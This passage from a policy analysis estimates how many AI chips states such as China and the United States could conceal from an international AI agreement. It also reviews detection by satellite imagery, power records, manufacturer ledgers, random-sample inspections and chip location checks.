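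The main error is in the price, which analysts know only to within about 13%, so the state could leave out chips worth $1.3 billion without creating a clear discrepancy. It would gain most by hiding B200s, because $1.3 billion buys about 88,000 H100e of B200s but only about 46,000 H100e of Hoppers. If the state had also paid 13% less per chip than analysts assumed, it could hide about twice as much.

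Customs records miss smuggled chips, and a state could claim to have re-exported chips that are still in the country. The resulting gap can be large, as in the Megaspeed case, where the missing GPUs make up 37% of the company's known imports and, by Epoch AI's estimate, provide more computing power than the 90,000 H100e in the table.

Under an agreement, these missing GPUs might increase the margin for several countries at once. They could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or China, so each country's estimate would have to allow for them. But only one country could be hiding any particular chip, so the margins of different states can't simply be added together.

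China obtains chips through legal imports, smuggling and its own factories. The next table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for legally imported and domestic chips and Epoch AI's for smuggled ones.

| Source of China's chips | Low | Central | High | Central minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 65,000 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1.1 million | 344,000 |
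| Smuggling | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | 370,000 |

If these errors are independent, the differences in the last column combine to about 510,000 H100e, or a quarter of China's estimated holdings. Legal imports add almost nothing to this total, because foreign companies sold the chips and reported the revenue. Eliminating the uncertainty about smuggling would reduce the total only to about 350,000, because domestic production would still be uncertain.

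Smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's stock in the median estimate, but they could make up 19% to 57% of China's. The upper end of that range is the main reason China's margin could be as high as 1.5 million.

The Chinese government might not know the true number either. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, but companies that bought them may still prefer not to disclose the purchases. An honest declaration could therefore be incomplete, and the other parties couldn't easily tell the omission from cheating.

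A state with its own factories can also add to a hidden stock after the agreement begins. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario for Huawei's Ascend chips needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, and the rest can go to phones and other products.

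SemiAnalysis expects SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. If the number is 20 million, each 1% of capacity that SMIC secretly moved to AI would produce 200,000 dies. A Huawei 910C uses two, so this would be enough for 100,000 chips, or about 77,000 H100e, if Huawei had enough memory. Foreign analysts would need to know how SMIC divides its wafers among products to within a few percentage points, and no public data is that precise.

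Stored parts are a further problem because they can be assembled into chips later. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled processor dies and high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect. A declaration that listed only finished chips could be complete when the agreement began and badly out of date a year later, even if the factories had made no new dies.

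Most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 to large American cloud providers. Some of these chips are in other countries, which would have to declare them, so the number in the United States is lower and less certain.

If outsiders know the American total of 16 million H100e no more accurately than the world total, the error is about 20%, or 3.2 million H100e. That is more than the highest estimate for all the chips in China. Even if they knew the American total to within 3%, the error would be 480,000 H100e, roughly the same as a 25% error in the estimate for China.

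This could make it hard to agree on a fair tolerance. If each side were allowed a 5% discrepancy, China could leave out 100,000 H100e and the United States 800,000. If both had to meet the same limit in H100e, the count of American chips would have to be eight times as accurate in percentage terms.

Foreign verifiers would also depend heavily on American sources. Estimates of the American stock start from Nvidia's revenue, Broadcom's remarks to investors and Amazon's announcements. Listed companies can't easily falsify their accounts, but a purchase could stay secret without false accounts, because Nvidia reports revenue by broad customer group and publishes no list of its buyers. One per cent of its data centre revenue for the year to October 2026 was about $3.3 billion, which would buy enough B300s to supply more than 190,000 H100e at Epoch AI's prices.

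Component suppliers provide some independent evidence, because TSMC is in Taiwan and two of the three main memory makers are in South Korea. But if 10% of a year's memory or packaging is unexplained, as in Epoch AI's estimates, the unexplained part is enough for about 2 million H100e. This check therefore couldn't rule out a hidden American stock larger than China's central margin.

Even less is known about who uses the chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100e through cloud services. These chips aren't hidden, but cloud providers don't publish how much of their capacity Chinese customers use and, according to the essay, apparently don't tell the American government either.

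The 3.2 million figure is an accounting limit and almost certainly more than the US government could hide in practice. Private companies own most of these chips and use them to earn money. The government would have to buy a large number or persuade the owners to take part, and many employees, lenders and customers might notice. Public information can't show how much smaller the practical limit is.

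### Published estimates of hidden chips

Few researchers have tried to estimate how many chips could be hidden, and their figures measure different things.

| Source | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips worldwide that analysts probably couldn't trace to an owner | About 1 million |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Size of one actively concealed site that they can't rule out | 10,000–100,000 H100e |
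| AI Futures Project | Share of chips that a proposed agreement would fail to track | 1.5% |

Koopmanschap and Barten get the 1 million by starting with the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI hasn't traced to a named company. They judge that researchers could trace much of this, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

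The 1 million figure isn't a firm bound, because the reduction from 4.5 million rests on judgement. It also assumes that the 15.7 million traced chips are where analysts think they are. A state could hide some of its own companies' chips if the public estimates for those companies were too low. The figure covers the whole world, so many of these chips probably belong to unrelated owners in different countries. As an estimate of what one state could hide, it may be too low for the United States and too high for most other states.

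The figure for a single site isn't a limit on how much a state could hide either, since a state could have several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a hidden site of 100,000 H100e difficult but not impossible, and describe the effects of active concealment as very uncertain.

The 1.5% comes from an agreement proposed in *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the agreement would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. The remaining 1.5% of the mid-2026 stock of about 32 million H100e would be about 480,000 H100e. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e.

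The proposal aims for 98.5% accuracy, which no one has demonstrated. An error of 1.5% is far smaller than the 20% error in the world total or the 25% error for China, so the plan would require much better records than the public ones.

None of these works calculates a margin for a particular state from the error in the count of its chips, so the three margins above have no direct published counterpart. The China figure is the best supported, because researchers have published ranges for each of its parts. The American figure is the weakest, because it applies the worldwide percentage error to one country.

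### Growth dilutes a hidden stock, but a halt preserves it

If inspectors track all new chips, a stock hidden at the start of an agreement becomes a smaller share of the total as the world makes more. The table shows this decline for a hidden stock that starts at 5% of all chips.

| Time since the agreement | Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Stock grows 2.6-fold a year | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
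| One year | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Two years | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Three years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |

In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The covert project's 500,000 would be 0.25% of that.

This dilution depends on tracking almost all the chips that factories make. If 1% of new chips also escaped the count during a year of 3.3-fold growth, the hidden share would fall only to 2.2%, and the number of hidden chips would rise by almost half. If 5% escaped, the share wouldn't fall, and the hidden stock would more than triple. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can account for all new chips, they need to find only those that a state hid before the agreement began.

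When production stops, new chips no longer dilute the hidden stock. The hidden share stays at 5% if hidden and declared chips fail at the same rate, but the rates may differ. Suppose 10% of the declared chips fail each year, while the hidden ones sit unused in storage and all survive. After three years, the hidden share would rise to 6.7%.

Whether dilution makes an agreement safer depends on what the parties fear. If they fear that a cheater will overtake them, the cheater's share of the world's computing power matters, and rapid growth in declared chips reduces the danger. But if they fear that anyone will train a prohibited model, the absolute amount of hidden computing power matters, and 500,000 hidden H100e are as dangerous in a world with 200 million as in a world with 20 million.

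## What a hidden stock could train, and how visible it would be

The central estimate of China's concealable margin is 500,000 H100e. How much that matters depends on what so many chips could train. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, often abbreviated to FLOP, and a stock of chips converts into operations by multiplication:

**training operations = H100e × peak operations per second of an H100 × utilisation × seconds**

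Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI uses a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for an H100. With a utilisation of 40%, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days would perform:

**100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations**

Training in a 16-bit format would halve the peak speed, and the result would be about 3 × 10²⁶. The table gives both figures for three stocks. The second stock is 1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the third is the median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China.

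| Stock | Operations in 90 days, 8-bit | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 H100e | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 660,000 H100e | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The first column is the better guide to what a skilled developer could do, because the major laboratories train in 8-bit formats. Treaty drafts don't always use 8-bit speeds. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, rates 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). That figure is the chips' 16-bit speed. A treaty that didn't specify the number format would leave the capacity of a stock ambiguous by a factor of two.

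The calculation also assumes that the chips work together efficiently. A mix of smuggled and domestic chips of different ages would probably fall short of 40%. But a covert project could run for longer than 90 days. In a year, 100,000 H100e could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

### Known models and legal limits

The next table shows how many H100e it would take to complete each training run, or reach each limit, in 90 days, again at 40% utilisation and 8-bit speed. The first four limits and the model estimates come from Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and the last limit comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

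| Training run or limit | Operations | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' limit on fine-tuning | 10²³ | 16 |
| Scher and colleagues' limit on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 160 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 1,600 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| California's SB 53 threshold | 10²⁶ | 16,000 |
| Highest limit in the treaty proposals | 10²⁷ | 160,000 |

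The two laws allow training above their thresholds. The EU requires safety evaluations of models above 10²⁵ operations, and California requires developers above 10²⁶ to publish information and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. The proposed treaties would ban training above their limits.

With 100,000 H100e, a state could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in about ten days. Published estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 go up to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips 73 days.

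It is less clear how such a stock compares with the newest models, because there is little public data on closed models trained after early 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computation used in leading training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 400,000 H100e for 90 days. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. If so, even 660,000 hidden H100e would be about a quarter of what the leading developer was using.

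Developers also do many experiments before the final training run, and some runs fail. A covert team with 100,000 H100e therefore could not use every operation in the first table on one model unless it already knew exactly how to train it.

### A small share can be a large project

The 100,000 H100e in these examples are 0.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. That percentage understates how large the stock would be compared with a leading AI developer's, because most of the world's chips belong to companies that use them for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, cloud services and much else.

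It is therefore more useful to compare a hidden stock with the computing power of a single developer. Epoch AI calculates from disclosed power capacity that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A state that hid 100,000 H100e would have about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4. China's central margin of 500,000 is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and the smuggling estimate of 660,000 is about what xAI used at the end of 2025.

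OpenAI also had to serve its customers with those chips. A secret project without customers could devote a larger share of its stock to research and training, so the comparison may understate what the hidden chips could do. But the comparison also leaves out OpenAI's researchers, data and experience, which a covert project might find harder to obtain than chips.

### Better algorithms lower the number that matters

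Comparing two models gives a rough idea of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet it did better than the original GPT-4 on most published tests. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, which implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of almost three each year.

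One pair of models is weak evidence for a trend, and GPT-4's total is an estimate. As an illustration, though, if the compute needed fell threefold each year, a dangerous model that took 100,000 H100e to train in 90 days when an agreement began would take about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this also means more parties could break an agreement. Perhaps only a government could hide 100,000 H100e, but a company or a smuggling ring could plausibly obtain 3,700. They suggest that restrictions on research might slow the fall, but don't estimate by how much.

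### Power and buildings

Chips need electricity, cooling, a building and staff to train a model. An H100 uses about 1.47 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and network equipment, so a megawatt supports about 680 of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that three of the largest sites with Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

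| IT power | Capacity with H100s | Capacity with Blackwells | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 6,800 H100e | 12,000 H100e | 4–7 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 megawatts | 68,000 H100e | 120,000 H100e | 4–7 × 10²⁶ |
| 500 megawatts | 340,000 H100e | 600,000 H100e | 2–4 × 10²⁷ |

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to a site's power needs. A 10-megawatt site filled with Blackwell chips could complete a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in about 90 days.

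These conversions suggest that the practical limit on a hidden stock is well below the accounting margins in the previous section. China's margin of 500,000 H100e would need about 420 to 740 megawatts of IT power if all the chips ran at once. The American margin of 3.2 million would need 2.7 to 4.7 gigawatts, or 18% to 31% of the combined capacity of the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI had mapped by late November 2026. It is hard to imagine several gigawatts of chips running unnoticed.

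The cost of the buildings supports the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's model, construction, land and power connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding the computing equipment. A state that already had the chips would still have to spend about $1.2 billion on a 100-megawatt site and $6 billion on a 500-megawatt one.

Better hardware will weaken this constraint for new chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 904,000 H100e with 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, raising its computing power per megawatt from 840 to almost 2,300 H100e. At the later ratio, 100,000 H100e would need only 44 megawatts. But a stock hidden before an agreement begins would consist of older chips, whose power needs will not fall.

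### What outsiders could see at different sizes

Satellites can detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the machinery to remove it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and considers all three together enough to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. But Scher and Thiergart think that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and that they may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

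Detection starts to become unreliable at about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site of this size could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need a kind of cooling that is rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A small building with a large array of towers would therefore stand out. Below 10 megawatts, the equipment looks more like what hospitals, hotels and offices use.

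The evidence for this boundary is limited and comes mostly from one image classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested on known data centres in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. None of these tests involved a state trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than public researchers can.

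Electricity records would help little in finding a hidden stock of this size. The world had hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large and steady load. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. An investigator with full access to a country's power records could draw up a list of suspicious sites but would still have to visit them.

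**At 100 megawatts**, all the physical signs are larger, and fewer other kinds of building could produce them. Builders have to clear land, put up large structures and connect them to the grid, which takes months or years. Free satellite images are detailed enough to show the clearing and the new roofs. Even so, Epoch AI warns that its list may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, though their owners had no particular reason to hide them, and that together these sites could contain a significant amount of computing power.

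**A 500-megawatt site** would be one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Only four of the sites that Epoch AI has mapped are larger, and the largest is Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. A 500-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a city, and a foreign government would almost certainly see it. That government might still not know what was inside, because the state could describe the site as an ordinary data centre. At this scale, the government would learn more from an inspection than from another satellite image.

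In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are hopeful about infrared images, because computing hardware produces heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, unlike most buildings. Both signs appear only when the chips are running, which may be too late. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 35 hours and California's 10²⁶ in 15 days. A stock of 500,000 would reach 10²⁷ in a month. If an agreement set its limit anywhere in that range, the other parties would need to find the site during construction, or the chips before anyone switched them on.

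People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the main ways to find undeclared data centres, and note that states could start using them without new technology. They also say it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. This should work best against large projects, which have more employees and suppliers who could talk.

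### How well researchers can measure the sites they know

Epoch AI's list gives some idea of how much AI computing power public sources can reveal. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating total, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* draws on the same project and recommends imagery as one of several methods for monitoring a future agreement.

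Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, then converts this into IT power. It calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and in others they were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted its model using some of the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate at a new site than in these comparisons.

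Larger errors occur. Researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, so Epoch AI's model initially estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of its size. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

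Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power adds a second error. New Carlisle has the highest power capacity on the list but only the third-highest computing power, because its Trainium2 chips provide about 790 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, provides about 1,240. An analyst who knew a site's power capacity exactly but not which chips it used could misjudge its computing power by a factor of 1.6.

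These errors also matter for declared sites. Suppose a state declares a 500-megawatt data centre with 600,000 H100e. If the satellite estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, images alone could not rule out another 240,000 H100e in the same buildings, but inspectors could count the chips.

The 46% coverage figure may not hold for hidden sites. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and its earlier research, and confirms the details with building permits. A secret site would have no announcement and possibly no public permit. Most of the listed sites are also in the United States, where such documents are easiest to get. But Epoch AI is a small organisation that relies on commercial images and doesn't try to cover every site. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should do better, though nobody outside these agencies can say how much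 better.

People who favour an agreement disagree about how much this matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, argues that finding existing chips would be only slightly harder than tracking new ones, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as a violation comes to need less computing power. The two views are compatible if the dangerous amount is 500,000 H100e, but not if it is 5,000.

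### Whether small sites could work together

All these size thresholds are based on the assumption that a training run takes place at one site, but Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to spread a run across many sites. Developers have traditionally preferred a single site because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data.

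Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated how far dispersed training could go under the strictest registration limit in the literature, the 16 H100e in Scher and colleagues' draft. He concludes that such training could exceed the thresholds in existing laws and proposals, and that regulators therefore can't rely on finding large data centres.

In the simulation, dispersal also becomes much less efficient at larger scales. Near 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, it reduces model quality only slightly. At 10²⁶, the model would be only about as good as one trained at a single site with 2 × 10²⁵ well-allocated operations. Dispersal is thus a serious problem for an agreement with a very low training limit, but less of one for an agreement aimed at the largest models. Larger sites would reduce the loss but be easier to find.

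These results are extrapolated from published experiments to runs that nobody has attempted. Rahman says he generally chose pessimistic assumptions about performance at larger scales, and large laboratories are still improving the methods. The penalty could therefore shrink, like the number of operations needed for a given ability.

MIRI reaches a more reassuring conclusion in its post about the same research. It proposes that registration should also depend on how much memory a group of chips has, and estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. There would then be tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report the operation, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep this secret.

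The risk that at least one site is exposed rises quickly with the number of sites. If each site independently has a 0.1% chance of exposure during the project, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 37% with 1,000 sites and less than 1% with 5,000. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the risks may not be independent, since a state that can silence the staff at one site may be able to do so at all of them.

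Rahman warns that a regulator who found a small group of chips might still be unable to prove that they belonged to a larger training run. MIRI expects inspectors to look for evidence linking one site to others, but acknowledges that an evader could make this difficult.

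## How records and inspections would narrow the margin

A state could split its hidden chips among sites too small for outsiders to notice, so the other parties would need to count chips more accurately as well as search for them better. The number of unaccounted-for chips is the number acquired, minus those retired and those declared and located. Sales ledgers would improve the first figure, proof of destruction the second, and inspections the third. How big a gap could pass for an error depends mostly on the least accurate of the three.

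### Manufacturers' records

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, which models they were and who bought them. If it gave inspectors its sales ledger, they wouldn't have to estimate prices, which cause most of the error in public counts of its chips, or guess how revenue divides between Hopper and Blackwell. Broadcom and Google have equivalent records for TPUs, and Amazon has them for Trainiums. Amazon's records would have prevented Epoch AI's overcount of 1.1 million chips.

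A ledger with serial numbers would be more useful than a list of totals. Inspectors could match each chip in a data centre to a sale and notice if two countries had declared the same one.

A company could leave sales out of its ledger, so inspectors would compare the ledger with its suppliers' records. Suppose Nvidia reports making 1 million B200s in a year. Each contains eight stacks of HBM, so at a packaging yield of 90% Nvidia would have needed about 8.9 million stacks. If the memory makers' ledgers show that they delivered 10 million, the other 1.1 million would be enough for 125,000 more working B200s, or about 316,000 H100e. Nvidia might have that memory in storage, or the true yield might be 80%, which would account for all 10 million stacks. An analyst with only public data would have to guess, but inspectors could visit the warehouse and read the packaging plant's test results.

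This comparison requires records from TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore also need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea.

Companies might object that a ledger would let competitors see who is buying chips and when, though they could leave out prices, which inspectors don't need. Governments have a stronger reason to refuse, because the records could help a rival locate their largest computing sites and might include purchases by military or intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could expose sensitive information.

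A manufacturer's ledger also records only the first buyer. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the seller's records would have shown a sale to the front company. Scher and Thiergart propose a central registry, updated at every sale, in which owners list their chips and locations. They rate its feasibility as high and think it could be ready in less than a year. The registry would record honest resales, but a smuggler would leave the old entry unchanged, so someone would still have to check that each chip was at its listed location.

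### Declaring the chips already sold

Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to account for. Manufacturers may still have the invoices, but owners have since moved, resold or thrown away some of the chips. Suppose the invoices show that a country imported 100,000 chips. Inspectors find 92,000 there and 2,000 in other countries, and see the remains of 5,000 that failed. They would then have the serial numbers of the 1,000 still missing, which are much more useful than a margin of error because inspectors would have a lead if one of those chips later turned up in a repair shop.

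Scher and Thiergart would begin with physical inspections because these need no new technology. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the declared chips was present. If chips could be removed between visits, cameras and perimeter controls would monitor them continuously.

They also suggest moving chips into a small number of data centres, without changing who owns or uses them. A country with 900,000 chips at 180 sites could move them to 18 larger ones, so inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. After a deadline for the move, any large group of AI chips elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what it was for. The draft treaty that bans groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities applies the same principle.

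Consolidation could be expensive. If the 900,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power. If the country had to build all the new sites, the buildings, land and power connections would cost about $16 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt. A government might also worry that putting most of its computing power in a few places would make it easier to attack.

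Owners of smuggled chips might not declare them for fear of losing them or exposing their suppliers. A period for declaring chips without punishment might bring some of these chips into the count, though nobody knows how many.

Broken and scrapped chips are another weak point. If the 7% loss that Epoch AI estimated for installed Nvidia computing power applied to all chips, about 140,000 H100e would have failed in China and 1.1 million in the United States. Owners may have thrown many of these away without a record. A state could hide working chips by claiming to have scrapped them if inspectors accepted every such claim, but rejecting every claim would mean accusing honest states of cheating.

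Maintenance logs from large data centres could help establish how often each chip model normally fails. If the logs supported a 7% loss and China claimed 10%, China would have to explain the extra 60,000 H100e. Once the agreement was in force, owners could keep each failed chip until an inspector had recorded its number and watched it being destroyed. Most of the error in the number of retired chips would then come from chips that failed before the agreement.

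### Inspection by random sample

Inspectors don't need to look at every declared chip to find out whether many are absent. If a share *d* of the declared chips is absent and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

**probability of detection = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ**

If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that inspectors find every chip in place in 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. The table shows how many checks would give the same chance for other shares of missing chips.

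| Share of declared chips absent | Absent from a declaration of 1 million | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If inspectors checked 300 chips and found them all, about 10,000 could still be missing from a declaration of 1 million, but 160,000 from a declaration of 16 million. Inspectors could reduce the second figure to 16,000 with about 3,000 checks, a small number for a stock of that size.

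The formula works only if inspectors choose individual chips at random from the whole declaration. Suppose all the missing chips belong to one of a country's 100 data centres. Inspectors who visit ten data centres at random have only a 10% chance of picking that one, however many chips they check at each.

Inspectors must also recognise dummy servers. If dummies fool them half the time, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of exposing a 1% gap, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Surprise matters too, because a state with enough warning could bring chips back for the inspection. The state could also refuse to let inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a violation.

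Sampling can show that a declaration is false but can't find chips the declaration leaves out. If a state owns 1 million chips and accurately declares 900,000, no declared chip is absent, so *d* is zero. Inspectors could check all 900,000 and find nothing wrong.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Jensen Huang said in November that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. But even a perfect count of deployed GPUs wouldn't explain why customs records show about 50,000 more.

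### What a location check proves

An inspector's visit shows where a chip is on one day. Between visits, the chip could report its location using the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signed reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, whatever signed it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

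The method can't distinguish between neighbouring cities such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this imprecision, because an owner could prove roughly where a chip is without revealing the exact site.

The server locates the key, which may not be in the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key from a chip in China, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the replies with it. Scher and Thiergart say H100s contain such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They think existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable governments, and that designing and testing more secure ones would take at least two years. Once production began, the new chips would take more than a year to make up a large part of the world's stock.

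For older chips, Baker and colleagues describe a tamper-proof enclosure that would contain the chip and a small, secure processor. An attempt to extract the key could destroy the chip. Engineers might need one to two years to develop the enclosure and another year to manufacture and install it, and they could install it only on chips that someone had already found. Baker and colleagues expect that some insecure chips might have to be replaced instead.

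Location checks help confirm that declared chips haven't moved, but they add little to the search for undeclared ones, because nobody expects a reply from a chip that isn't in the register. A registered chip also sends no reply if its owner has switched it off or disconnected it. If 2% of a million registered chips were silent, inspectors would have to look for 20,000 chips in person.

Each side would also have to trust the other's hardware. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. American officials would probably have similar doubts about a location check that Huawei designed.

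### Nvidia's software and the American bill

The nearest thing to this system in late 2026 is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centre operators install to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia explained in May that each GPU can measure its own firmware and configuration and sign the results with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia service then compares the results with the expected values, daily or on request. This confirms that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. TRT World reported that the software was expected to estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

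The signed check can confirm the identity of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs but not Hoppers, although the program can monitor Hoppers in other ways. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025.

Use of the program was largely voluntary until November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that month that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, but that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the program. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

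Nvidia said the program already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of today's total. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits.

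Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package by 4 December. Congress hadn't yet passed the package or released its final text.

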